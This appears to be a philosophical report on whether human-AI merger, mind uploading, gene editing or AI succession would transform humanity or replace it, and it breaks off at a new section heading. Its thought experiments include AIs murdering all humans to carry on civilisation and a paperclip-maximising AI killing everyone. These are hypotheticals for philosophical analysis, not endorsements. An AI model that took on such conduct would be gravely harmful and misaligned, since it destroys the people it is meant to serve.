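# Human-AI merger, uploading and enhancement: when humanity is transformed and when it is replaced

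## What transformation and replacement mean, with five test cases

Transformation is a change that humanity survives, however different it becomes. In replacement, humanity ends and something else takes its place, whether or not the successor is better. Suppose that in a thousand years our descendants share neither our bodies nor our way of thinking, but they trace their ancestry to us, keep our records, and perhaps still call themselves human. Humanity may have been transformed, or it may have ended along the way and been replaced.

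People who talk about the future of AI already disagree over what counts as transformation and what counts as replacement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could act as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could find a way to merge with the machines, which he offered as the way to survive. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, regards merging as a friendlier name for replacement, because it would turn people into posthumans, beings descended or derived from humans whose capacities lie far outside the present human range. Altman and Torres could agree on every physical step of the process and still disagree about whether humanity would continue through it.

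### Enhancement, interfaces, merger and uploading

Enhancement means raising human capacities beyond the normal range by genetic, medical or technical means. A drug that gave people better memories than any healthy person has now would count. So would a gene edit that stopped ageing, though people could still die in accidents or by violence. A pacemaker would not count, since it only brings a heartbeat back to normal. Torres sees pacemakers, cochlear implants and the electrodes that ease Parkinson's disease as part of one long history that began with the stone tools of *Homo habilis*, and instead draws the important line between technologies that enhance "humanity as humanity" and technologies that make us into something else. That may be right, but the two sides disagree about where that line falls, so pointing to it can't settle their dispute.

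A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. To read signals, the device uses electrodes on or in the brain to pick up the electrical activity of nerve cells, and software works out from the pattern what the person is trying to do, such as move a cursor to the left. To write signals, it sends small pulses of current that make nerve cells fire. Because the interface only carries signals, its effect on the person depends heavily on what it connects to and how much of the thinking happens there.

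Merger means joining human brains and AI so closely that they work as one mind. Someone who steers a cursor with an implant is still using a tool separate from their mind. In a merged mind that separation would disappear, and a thought might start in brain tissue, continue in a machine and come back without the person being able to notice a border. Altman has used the word more loosely, for anything from a close friendship with a chatbot to uploading our brains into the cloud, and Torres counts students who hand over their critical thinking to chatbots as a small step in the same direction. Neither end of Altman's range is merger in the strict sense, because a person and a chatbot remain separate however close their friendship, and an upload may leave no living brain to join with a machine.

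Uploading means making a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Writers call the model an upload or an emulation. A scanner records the brain's nerve cells and their connections, software rebuilds the network, and a computer runs it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition of an upload as a mind "transferred from a biological brain to a computer". Bostrom adds that a successful upload would keep the original's memories, skills, values and consciousness. His definition claims much more than the first one. "Transferred" suggests that the person has moved, but an observer could confirm only that the computer behaves as the person used to. The person may have moved, or may have died and left an excellent copy. Torres thinks uploads would soon be very unlike us either way, since they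 would never age and could share memories and personality traits until the boundaries between individuals became porous.

### Three questions that people run together

Suppose three people are arguing about uploading. One says it will let everyone live forever, another says it would be the end of humanity, and the third says the uploads would be happier than we are. They may all be right, because each is answering a different question: whether each person survives, whether humanity survives, and whether the outcome is good.

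Personal survival is different from the survival of humanity. A new generation takes over every thirty years or so and the old one dies, and, as Torres remarks, no one finds this problematic. Humanity has outlived everyone who was alive in 1850. Philosophers can call this collective persistence, meaning that humanity remains the same group over time, whatever happens to its members. The reverse is harder to picture but not absurd. Everyone now alive might survive as an individual but change so much that the group they formed was no longer humanity.

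Whether humanity is transformed or replaced is a separate question from whether the outcome is good. In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, openly argued for replacement. He said that if artificial creatures could live much better lives than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and leave them the resources. Someone else might agree that humanity had come through a great change as itself and still think the change a disaster, because the people who came through it were miserable. What is good for humanity can conflict with what is good for people even without new technology. Finneron-Burns gives the example of climate change. If it threatens our survival, drastic cuts in consumption could help humanity last longer while making the lives of people now alive worse.

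Two people can also agree that an outcome is bad, but for different reasons. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. Two people would probably agree that it would be bad if a pandemic wiped us out. One is thinking of the suffering and the roughly 8 billion lives cut short. The other is also thinking of everyone who would never be born, a number that Carl Sagan put at 500 trillion if humanity lasted another 10 million years. They would disagree about an extinction in which nobody suffered or died early.

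### What "extinct" can mean

"Extinction" has several meanings when people apply it to humanity, so asking whether humanity has gone extinct is no simpler than asking whether it has been replaced. Torres counts at least six kinds of human extinction, four of which matter here.

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, defines three kinds of human extinction. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Final extinction happens if the species disappears and has no successors. Normative extinction happens if we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres describes a fourth kind, phyletic extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* turns into a new, posthuman species, in the comments under *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

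These meanings diverge in one of Torres's scenarios. Within a generation or two, genetic engineering produces a new species of posthumans, who perhaps also connect their brains to the internet and stop ageing. Then the last unmodified humans die out. Humanity has gone extinct in the terminal sense, because *Homo sapiens* is gone for good, but not in the final sense, because it has left successors. To say whether it has gone extinct in the normative sense, we would have to know what the posthumans are like and decide what they ought to be like.

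In the next scenario, an old one in discussions of AI risk, people build a powerful AI and give it the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone on Earth for the atoms in their bodies. This too is terminal extinction without final extinction, because Torres counts anything that comes after us, including the AI, as a successor. It is also a clear case of normative extinction, since nothing happens from then on except the manufacture of paperclips. In a subtler version, machines do everything we do, including music, science and poetry, but feel nothing. People who think nothing has value without consciousness would consider that world no better than one with no successors.

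Finneron-Burns considers the possibility that we might evolve into another species of the genus *Homo*, and presumes that most scholars of existential risk would not call this human extinction or see anything especially bad in it. That seems a fair guess about their views, but it depends on the further assumption that the new species would have greater capacities than ours, which evolution does not guarantee.

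Rubén Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, reduces Torres's scheme to a contrast between losing the species and losing the properties we care about, and argues that either could happen without the other. If people turned their minds into software and kept them on servers, the species might end while thought and feeling continued. Mantella illustrates the opposite case with the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* survives without what we would call its humanity. A worsening climate might do something similar, Mantella suggests, leaving people who are still biologically human but live lives we would hardly recognise as human. Strictly, the climate case does not fit Torres's 2023 definition, which requires successors, because it involves only more humans. It is still a useful extension, because it shows that people could lose what they value about humanity without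 any new species appearing.

The labels for extinction vary between sources. In the Daily Nous exchange, Torres used "terminal" for an extinction that leaves no successors, which the 2023 article calls "final". Mantella uses "phyletic" for the end of the species, however it comes about.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman was among those who signed. People who want *Homo sapiens* to last could sign it, but so could people who would be content for conscious machines to succeed our species. Torres concludes that the sentence "I oppose human extinction" is "meaningless without further details", and applies this point to Elon Musk in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. Musk sides with "humanists" against "extinctionists", but Torres counts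 him as an extinctionist because his company Neuralink works towards joining brains to AI.

Torres is campaigning here as well as classifying, and some of the charges are hasty. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, writes that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander its potential. Torres takes this sort of remark as a sign of indifference to whether *Homo sapiens* survives, but someone can want people to be free to change without wanting the unchanged ones gone. Still, the word "extinction" is ambiguous, whether or not one shares Torres's opinion of Silicon Valley.

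### The five test cases

Arguments about transformation and replacement are easier to compare when they are about the same events. The five cases below are illustrations made for this report, not forecasts, and each is much tidier than anything that would really happen.

- Sudden Replacement: AIs kill everyone within a week and carry on civilisation. The power stations, the laboratories and the libraries all keep running.
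- Slow Handover: over 300 years people stop having children, and AIs inherit. Three centuries is several lifetimes, so the decline is gradual, with fewer births in each generation until the last person dies.
- Merger: everyone adds machine parts to their brain, a little at a time, and the machine parts do more and more of the thinking. In the end people drop the biological part.
- Mass Upload: scanners record everyone's brain within a single year. The bodies die, and the uploads run on computers.
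- Edited Descent: parents edit their children's genes, those children edit their own children's, and so on for 500 generations, or about 15,000 years at thirty years each. The people born at the end could not interbreed with us.

*Homo sapiens* no longer exists at the end of any of the five cases, at least if belonging to a species depends on being able to interbreed. All five are therefore terminal extinctions in Torres's sense, but none is a final extinction, because each leaves successors. Anyone who thinks humanity survives in only some of the cases needs a reason other than whether the species survives or leaves successors.

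Many differences between the cases could separate transformation from replacement. Sudden Replacement and Slow Handover leave the same kind of heirs in charge, but Sudden Replacement involves killing and takes a week, while Slow Handover takes centuries and kills no one. Merger and Mass Upload both end with minds that began in human brains and now run on machines, though Merger gets there in small steps and Mass Upload in one large one. Edited Descent is the only case whose heirs are living creatures, born to parents in an unbroken line from us. Yet after 15,000 years of editing, they might think less like us than an upload would the day after the scan.

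Which of these differences matter depends on what humanity is, and there are four main views of that. The first is that humanity is a species of embodied people. Finneron-Burns defends a version on which humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. The second is that humanity is its abilities and aims, whoever or whatever has them. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents we create. The third is that how the change happens matters most, and that humanity could continue through a gradual merger with machines. The fourth is that no deep fact separates transformation from replacement. On this view, once we know who descended from whom, what they remember, what they value and how quickly the change happened, there is nothing left to discover about whether humanity really survived.

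## The view that humanity is a species of embodied people

The simplest form of this view is that humanity lasts exactly as long as *Homo sapiens* does and, like any other species, would go extinct when its last member died. We can apply this criterion without deciding whether our successors are happy, clever or worthy of being called humanity. It also includes every living person. A newborn baby and someone with advanced dementia belong to the species as much as anyone else, though both might fail a test of reasoning.

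The criterion is only as clear as the idea of a species, though, and biologists disagree about how to define one. *Could there be a superhuman species?* (Oderberg 2014) cites a count of more than twenty definitions in current debate.

### What a species is

The best-known definition of a species, which the biologist Ernst Mayr gave in 1942, is a group of populations whose members can breed with each other in nature but not with outsiders. Horses and donkeys are separate species because their offspring, mules, are nearly always sterile. The definition works well for animals that are alive at the same time, but less well across long periods. In Edited Descent, the people born at the end could not interbreed with us, which suggests they are a new species. Yet each generation could presumably have interbred with the one before it, so no generation was the first of the new species. Biologists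 also apply the definition loosely. Many still class Neanderthals as a separate species, even though *Homo sapiens* had children with them.

Other definitions are based on shared descent. The entomologist Willi Hennig, who founded the modern method of classifying living things by their branching ancestry, held that a species begins when a lineage splits and ends when it splits again or dies out. A lineage that never splits remains one species, however much it changes. By Hennig's definition, the people at the end of Edited Descent would still be *Homo sapiens*, provided humanity had not divided into separate populations.

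The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull gave a deeper reason for thinking about species historically. In 1974 Ghiselin proposed that a species is an individual, like a single animal or a nation, and Hull developed the idea over the following years. On this view, a species has a beginning, a location and an end. Organisms belong to it because of where they came from, much as cells belong to a body, and they need not all share any essential trait. Most people think of a species as a kind of thing, like gold. Any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from, and if all gold vanished, new gold could form later. But if a bird exactly like the dodo evolved tomorrow from some other pigeon, it would not be a dodo, and the dodo would still be extinct.

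This thesis implies that AIs could not belong to our species, however closely they resembled us, because they would not be part of its lineage. It also implies that *Homo sapiens* has no essence that change could destroy. An individual can change enormously and still be the same individual, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly, so *Homo sapiens* could in principle survive the loss of language, reason and everything else we value about it.

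Biologists sometimes give a changing lineage a new species name even though no branch of it has died out. They call this anagenesis. Many palaeontologists have thought that *Australopithecus anamensis* turned into *Australopithecus afarensis*, the species of the fossil Lucy, in this way, though a skull described in 2019 suggests that the two overlapped for a time. Taxonomists in the far future might likewise give the people of Edited Descent a new name from the 300th generation on. Those people's bodies would really have changed, but no group would have died out at that point. Other taxonomists could put the boundary at the 200th generation, or draw none, and still agree about every birth, death and gene. If humanity ends when *Homo sapiens* does, its end in a case like this is partly a matter of naming, and it is hard to see why anyone should dread it.

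### Why a head count is not enough

Finneron-Burns objects to the plain biological criterion for a different reason. She doubts that most people really hold it, and describes three cases in which she argues that humanity no longer exists even though human beings do.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman. They can feed themselves and have children, but they cannot rebuild the population. Someone who spent a career trying to prevent human extinction would not be much comforted that a few happy people had survived. In The Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. People keep the same bodies, but they can no longer use complex language, make art or do science. In Hell on Earth, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps after a climate catastrophe or under a world dictatorship.

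The virus is the most convincing of the three, because it would leave *Homo sapiens* as just one more species of ape, and few people who hope that humanity has a future want that. Finneron-Burns also quotes a stranger case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which each generation starts from scratch, not knowing that earlier ones existed. These people can reason perfectly well, but Frick thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be gone, which suggests that it includes a shared culture and history. The last survivors raise the question of how many people humanity requires, and Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which needs some number of trees, though nobody can say how many.

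Hell on Earth is much less convincing. Its people can still talk, remember better times and plot against the dictator. If they overthrew him after fifty years, we would say that humanity had survived a terrible period. It would be odd to say that it had gone extinct and then come back. Finneron-Burns mentions an alternative, that flourishing gives humanity its value but isn't part of what humanity is. This fits the case better and separates whether humanity survives from whether the outcome is good.

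Finneron-Burns's verdicts so far are compatible with the view that humanity is just reason, culture and flourishing, whoever has them. To test this view, she imagines that everyone uploads. The uploads make discoveries, have emotions, feel no physical pain, have more leisure time and may live longer than we do. If humanity were only its abilities, it would continue without a single human being. She suspects that many people would resist this conclusion because they wanted humans to make the discoveries. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By that definition, universal uploading ends humanity, even if the uploads can do everything we can, and a future of intelligent machines without humans is no better than human extinction.

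She recognises that anyone who includes bodies in the definition needs to explain why bodies matter. Her brief explanation, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is that it matters to us that humans do these things, though it may not matter to the cosmos.

### Value from our own point of view

Williams (2006) argued in *The Human Prejudice* that the cosmos has no point of view. When something matters, it matters to someone, and human beings matter to us. This does not require us to think that we are better than everything else. When we hear that there are people in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone, without first asking how rational or self-aware each of them is.

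Some philosophers would rather value rationality or self-awareness, in whatever creature has them. Williams thought this was no better justified than valuing human beings. If these philosophers say that such abilities are better than others, they have returned to the cosmic point of view, and a neutral judge might be more impressed by insects. If they say that we happen to value rationality, we happen to value human beings too. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone 2013) uses this argument against transhumanists, who think we should be free, or encouraged, to enhance ourselves beyond present human limits, and who tend to regard species membership as morally irrelevant.

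Williams then imagined that benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know our history well arrive and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Anyone who recognises only universal principles might have to agree with them. Williams thought the only question left to ask such a person was "Which side are you on?" The philosopher Peter Singer replied that he would be on the side that does what is right, even if that meant our removal. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, admires Singer's candour but sides with Williams, and doubts that argument will ever fully reconcile the two. That doubt seems right, because the story about the aliens may help some people recognise that they already feel loyalty to humanity as such, but it will not create that loyalty in someone who lacks it.

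### Whether this loyalty resembles racism

People have used "she's one of us" to excuse a great deal of cruelty, and critics of Williams compare loyalty to one's species with racism. Williams pointed out that racists who had to defend themselves usually claimed, falsely, that other races were less intelligent or less moral, whereas people who say "it's a human being" do not seem to need any further claim. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that this difference is accidental, since a racist could drop the excuses and simply prefer his own race. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes work in practice, and had conceded that the difference does not prove the preference for humans innocent.

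Williams's second reply was that other animals cannot argue with us or ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced. The reply is a good one about animals, but it doesn't apply to posthumans or uploads, who could ask us why their lives should count for less. Williams saw this difficulty himself, and wrote that anyone who met intelligent aliens and asked only how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

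A more modest defence draws on Williams's comparison between loyalty to one's species and a people's wish to keep its own culture when another group wants to absorb it. Basques can want Basque life to continue without thinking that Basques have more rights than anyone else. Similarly, people could refuse to let uploads replace them and still owe fair treatment to any uploads that exist. The comparison with racism is a serious objection to mistreating our successors, but a much weaker objection to refusing to be replaced by them.

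### Keeping what already exists

Someone might also refuse a better replacement for reasons other than loyalty. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that we have reason to keep valuable things even when we could exchange them for more valuable ones. According to the *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of his essays, he was responding to a proposal that his Oxford college accept outside funding, and he wanted to keep the college as it was.

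Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) gives three grounds for this bias. We can value something as the particular thing it is, and not only for the amount of value in it. We can value it because of its special relation to us. And we should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything. Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) illustrates the general idea with someone who is always ready to leave their spouse for a similar person with slightly better qualities. Most of us would think this person had misunderstood marriage. Derek Shiller's proposal that we make way for happier artificial creatures looks like the same mistake on a larger scale.

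Philosophers disagree about whether the bias needs a special principle. Quigley reports Samuel Scheffler's objection that someone can value particular things without favouring those that already exist. Scheffler imagines a painter who cares about particular paintings but is keener to make new ones than to preserve old ones. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) instead explains many of Cohen's examples by arguing that a thing's history can be part of its value. A successor that seemed better than humanity might therefore not be better once we counted the history that would end with us.

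O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), agrees that ordinary theories of value can handle Cohen's own examples, but offers another that he thinks they can't handle. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists equally long in both, so anyone who prefers the second history seems to think that destruction is bad in itself. Quigley finds this example too abstract to explain how strongly people feel, and traces the bias to attachment. People become attached to the things that make up their lives, it hurts to lose them, and someone who is always trading up may be less happy than someone content with what they have.

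Whichever explanation is right, the argument has limits when applied to humanity. The bias is moderate, so successors with vastly better lives than ours might outweigh it. It also protects whatever exists now, and Cohen accepted, as Quigley notes, that it favours keeping a new thing over restoring the old one. After Mass Upload, the uploads would be the valuable things that exist, so we would have a reason to leave them alone. Above all, Cohen's argument applies only if uploading replaces one thing with another. Someone who thinks the uploads are still humanity can accept everything Cohen wrote and still hold that humanity has not been lost.

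### The Shakespeare test

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel wants humanity to stay human. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* (2022), he proposes testing this by asking whether a future civilisation still reflects aspects of Shakespeare's work, and whether its members could still appreciate the plays. If they could not, then love, jealousy, ambition and the troubles of parents and children must have changed so much that Shakespeare had nothing to say about them. Hoel adds that we could not judge such a future because our ethics would no longer apply. For example, murder might mean nothing to a mind that can copy itself without limit.

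Hoel's test would allow people to settle other planets and live healthily for hundreds of years. It would even allow them to do away with death, since many of the characters in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* are immortal. Hoel would let parents use gene editing to prevent disease but worries about editing for advantage. Parents who chose intelligence over empathy, and sex appeal over warmth, might raise a generation that saw Shakespeare as a Neanderthal and despised everyone else.

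A reader commented on the essay that we should get rid of humanness first, because the short-sightedness evolution gave us is wrecking the planet. The reader would edit that trait out. This is a fair challenge to Hoel's claim that being human is good in itself, but it doesn't challenge the test, which is meant to detect whether a future is human and could do so even if human futures were bad.

The more serious problem is that the test examines only minds. An upload that kept its original's memories and feelings would enjoy *Hamlet* as much as the original did. Hoel answers that the upload might not be conscious, in which case it would appreciate Shakespeare no more than a wall with "I LOVE SHAKESPEARE" painted on it. But then bodies matter only as a safeguard, because we know that living brains are conscious and do not know whether computers are. If we learned that uploads were conscious,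 they would pass the test.

### How much the body can change

Grau's defence of Williams has a similar problem. Savulescu imagines that we discover half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably be astonished and then carry on as before, and Savulescu concludes that species does not matter to us. Grau replies that Williams had in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than any theory of biology and would cover the silicon people too. This may well successfully defend Williams, but it does not help anyone who wants to count only beings of flesh as human. If the everyday idea can cover people made of silicon, it might also cover uploads who lived as we do in artificial bodies.

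Perhaps bodies matter because they do more than a list like "reason, culture and flourishing" suggests. Hoel describes the plaster casts at Pompeii, where people died holding hands and mothers sheltered their children. Much of what we care about comes from being creatures who are born helpless, need touch, fall ill and grow old. But if that is why bodies matter, an artificial body that did all of this would serve as well. Someone who still insists on flesh can then only say, with Williams, that we care about our own kind, and this will not persuade anyone who cares about something else.

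People who agree that humanity needs living bodies can still disagree about which bodies count. Finneron-Burns notes that in the scientific sense any member of the genus *Homo* is human, and limits the word to *Homo sapiens* only because the other species are extinct. Oderberg's definition is far broader. He rejects classification by ancestry, arguing that chemists classify gold by its structure and behaviour, not by how it formed after the Big Bang. Ghiselin and Hull would answer that gold is a kind and a species is not. For Oderberg a human being is a rational animal, and any rational animal is human, even one with the body of a parrot. On this view a superhuman species of living creatures is impossible, because its members would be human. Few people will accept the parrot example, but his definition would let the body change almost without limit while still excluding uploads, which have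 no metabolism and so are not animals.

### The five cases

On this view humanity ends in both Sudden Replacement and Slow Handover, though the killing makes Sudden Replacement much worse. Slow Handover ends humanity when the last person dies, by the plain biological criterion, or earlier by Finneron-Burns's definition, once too few people remain to keep a culture going. Mass Upload ends humanity within the year, even if the uploads remember their childhoods well.

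In Merger, machine parts do not change a person's species, just as an artificial hip does not. Under the plain criterion, humanity continues as long as the merged people have living bodies, and ends when they drop the biological part. That is an awkward point for humanity to end, because by then the biological part might be doing almost none of the thinking, and people might notice no difference when they lost it.

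People who hold this view disagree about Edited Descent. If interbreeding defines a species, *Homo sapiens* no longer exists by the end, though nobody could say when it disappeared. By Hennig's definition it still exists, and by Oderberg's the people at the end are human as long as they are animals who can reason. Finneron-Burns's definition gives no clear answer until someone specifies which bodies count as human. If any body in the genus *Homo* counts, whether humanity has survived 15,000 years of editing may depend on where taxonomists draw the boundary of the genus.

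## The view that humanity is its abilities and aims

If the fate of humanity can depend on where taxonomists draw a boundary, some people will conclude that bodies don't define humanity. They hold that humanity is a set of abilities and aims that now happen to belong to one species of ape, and that it lasts as long as its heirs have them. Bostrom and Ord are the view's best-known proponents, though they disagree about which abilities count.

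### What its holders value

Bostrom explained in 2013 why he defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than *Homo sapiens*. He saw no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. If our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us, that "need not be in any sense a catastrophe" (quoted in Finneron-Burns), and it might even be very desirable, depending on what they had become.

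In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes his reason for referring to humanity, which is that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. If we fail, he argues, the capacity to push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world. He concludes that any new moral agents we "give rise to" should also count as humanity. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes Ord as saying he loves humanity for "our capacity to flourish", not because we are *Homo sapiens*.

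The two definitions can classify the same being differently. If a machine could out-think every physicist but could not see why anyone's pain should be a reason to do anything, it would fit Bostrom's definition, provided that a machine can count as life, but not Ord's.

The philosopher Johann Frick gives a fuller list of what makes humanity special. As Finneron-Burns reports it, people can speak complex languages, reason, respond to moral considerations, make and enjoy art and music, and do science, and they have a sense of their own history. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick 2017) considers two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and these abilities help to explain why. Someone could accept the whole list as an account of why humanity is valuable without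 agreeing that humanity is nothing more than the items on it.

These abilities belong to humanity as a whole. Finneron-Burns remarks that she is unlikely to make a scientific discovery or sing at the Royal Opera House, yet Ord's talk of "our potential" includes her. The view can therefore include newborn babies and people with advanced dementia, who can belong to a group that does science without doing any themselves. But it then needs some other account of who belongs to the group.

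This view covers humanity's aims as well as its abilities. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described people who think that the sciences, the arts and moral progress matter more than any sum of happiness. They would consider extinction terrible because they think the highest achievements still lie ahead. Bruce Tonn, who writes about obligations to future generations, calls what we would leave behind "Unfinished Business".

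### The argument in steps

Put together, these ideas give the following argument:

1. What we would mourn in human extinction is the loss of certain abilities and of the projects that depend on them.
2. A successor of another species, or of no species, could have those abilities and carry on those projects.
3. If it did, we would not have suffered the loss we feared.
4. So humanity would have continued.

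The argument depends mostly on its first step. It works only if these losses are *all* that we would mourn, which that step doesn't say. The Stupid Virus, which leaves people alive but unable to reason, supports the weaker claim that humanity's abilities are essential to it. Similarly, if a village baker forgets how to bake, the village loses its bakery, even though the shop and the oven are still there. It doesn't follow that a supermarket selling identical bread is the village bakery.

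How much a successor could take over also depends on the project. Physics seems easy to hand on. If machines find the theory that physicists were looking for, the search has succeeded, whoever finished it. A building can also be handed on, as when other architects continued Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona after he died in 1926. Moral progress is harder to hand on. Someone trying to give up drink does not succeed if a sober person replaces them. Likewise, if kind machines took our place, the world might become more just, but humanity would not have become just.

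The conclusion also does not follow, because a successor might spare us everything we feared by being an excellent replacement for humanity.

### Who else would count

Without a condition about origins, the view is far too broad. Suppose a pandemic kills every human next year, while creatures in another galaxy who have never heard of us write poetry, study the stars and argue about justice. They have everything on Frick's list, so the view implies that humanity survived the pandemic, which nobody would say. If their civilisation is older than ours, the view also implies that humanity existed before there were any humans.

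Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating" excludes these aliens, but only because of where they come from. Suppose instead that 20 million years after the pandemic, the descendants of raccoons become poets and physicists. The phrase would include them, because they originated on Earth as much as we did. But Convergence Analysis quotes a 2009 remark by Bostrom that the fate of a species that evolved to fill our place "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity". In the same post, Convergence Analysis also describes a case in which people leave Earth for good and another intelligent species evolves there. For these reasons, it prefers the phrase "humanity or its 'descendants'".

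Requiring descent from us repairs the view better than requiring a shared birthplace, because descent is a real link with us. But if only abilities and aims mattered, clever raccoons who took up our unfinished work from the ruins of our libraries would do as well as our own descendants. Anyone who excludes the raccoons accepts that a connection with us matters too, which is close to what Williams said about caring for our own kind.

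It is also unclear what sort of connection would be enough. We would have given rise to our grandchildren, to uploads and to any AI that engineers built, including one that went on to kill the engineers. Ord requires moral agency, but this would not necessarily exclude a murderous AI, because a moral agent can respond to moral reasons in general and still act against them. People who have committed genocide were moral agents, which is why we blame them.

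### Survival or value

Bostrom (2009) writes in *The Future of Humanity* that the disappearance of our species may not be a disaster if, by then, new intelligent life "continues and expands on what we valued in old biological humanity". Conversely, a horrible world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential disaster even if the species survived.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom also worried that unguided evolution might keep producing complex, intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every form of being we care about. By his later definition, humanity would presumably continue in such a future because intelligent life from Earth would still exist, even though it would have lost everything that made its continuing worthwhile.

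Bostrom therefore seems to care more about whether the future is good than about whether humanity survives. Finneron-Burns complains that Bostrom, Ord and Tonn seem concerned with what humans have done or could do, and not with humans or human extinction at all. She draws the awkward consequence that, since human extinction is almost certain eventually, perhaps we should spend less effort on delaying it and more on making sure that conscious machines or uploads are ready to take over. A holder of the view could sensibly reply that there is good reason to keep humans going for now, because nobody yet knows how to make a conscious machine or how to tell that one is conscious, but this reason supports keeping humans only as a precaution.

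Convergence Analysis, though sympathetic to Ord, asks whose future it is before asking how good it is, which is some evidence from within the view that value is not all that matters. Its post considers defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the long-term potential for value in the universe, which should be the ideal definition if only value mattered. The post rejects this definition because the destruction of humanity's potential might not count as a catastrophe if other moral agents were likely to exist and do well. It prefers to keep humanity and its descendants in the definition, and accepts the odd result that a "catastrophe" might in theory not be bad at all.

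The best reply is that we choose our concepts for a purpose. Biologists need a concept of species to classify animals, but people who talk about the survival of humanity want to know what to protect, and a concept that picked out something we had no reason to protect would be useless to them. Medicine has already had to make a similar choice. For most of history, a person whose heart had stopped for good was dead, and nobody needed to ask whether the heart or the brain mattered more, because they failed together. Once ventilators could keep the heart beating after the brain had stopped working for good, doctors had to judge what matters in being alive, and many countries now accept the permanent loss of brain function as death. Uploading or gene editing might similarly separate the human body from human abilities, and we would then have to choose which matters to the survival of humanity.

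This is a good reason for saying that humanity has ended if it loses every ability we value, but a weaker one for saying that whatever has those abilities is humanity. When doctors declare a patient dead because her brain has stopped, they do not conclude that someone else with a working brain is the same patient, however alike the two are.

A concept with value built into it is also less useful in an argument. Derek Shiller thinks that happier artificial creatures should have our resources, and he calls the result our extinction. Someone who used Ord's definition could agree with him about the creatures' lives but call the same result the survival of humanity. They would seem to disagree about a fact, but they would differ only over what to call the result. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on research to keep humanity safe from AI, suggests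 that people might agree more easily on which scenarios are human extinction than on what benefits humanity, because their preferences are ill-defined, changeable and in conflict. We would lose that advantage if we had to settle what is valuable before we could recognise an extinction.

### The five cases

Edited Descent suits the view best. Bostrom's remark about interbreeding fits it exactly, and if the people born at the end can talk, reason and tell right from wrong, humanity has continued. But if parents edited out their children's moral sense over the generations, humanity might end even though every child had human ancestors. We can't tell from Frick's list how much people could lose before that happened. Losing all interest in music would hardly end humanity, though losing language might well do so.

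On this view, humanity continues in Mass Upload as long as the uploads keep our abilities and aims. Holders of the view need not decide whether anyone survived the scan. Bostrom deliberately sets that question aside when he discusses the effects of uploading, though he notes that whether uploads are conscious would be important for the meaning and value of a future full of them. He is confident that the species does not matter, but some others who work on AI risk are less sure. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists as an open question whether humanity would be extinct if only emulations remained, so the easier agreement it aims for may not extend to this case.

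The view's least believable result comes from Sudden Replacement. The AIs keep the laboratories and libraries running, they come from Earth, and people made them. If they are also conscious and capable of moral thought, the view implies that humanity survived the week in which they murdered every human being, and that the murderers are now humanity. Someone who holds the view can condemn the killing as strongly as anyone else, and can point out that real AIs which did this might feel nothing or care only about paperclips. But the first reply is about how bad the killing was and the second is about what the AIs would probably be like, so neither explains why conscious, thoughtful killers should count as the survivors.

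The view also does not distinguish Merger from Slow Handover. Suppose the machines are identical at the end of both cases, with the same intelligence, values and unfinished problems. In Merger, each of these minds began as a human being whose thinking gradually moved into hardware. In Slow Handover, engineers built the machines, and the last humans died childless. By Bostrom's definition, humanity continues in both cases because both populations are intelligent and come from Earth. By Ord's, it does too, because humans gave rise to both populations.

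A defender might reply that the machines in the two cases would differ, since merged minds would probably keep more of our memories and attachments. That may be so, but AIs that had learned from everything people ever wrote might share our values closely, and merged minds might drift from human values as the machine parts took over, so either could end up more like us. And even if they ended up identical, many people who would accept Merger for their children would dread Slow Handover, because in Merger the children might still be there at the end. If these people are right, whether humanity continues depends partly on how the machines acquired our abilities.

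## The view that humanity continues through gradual merger with machines

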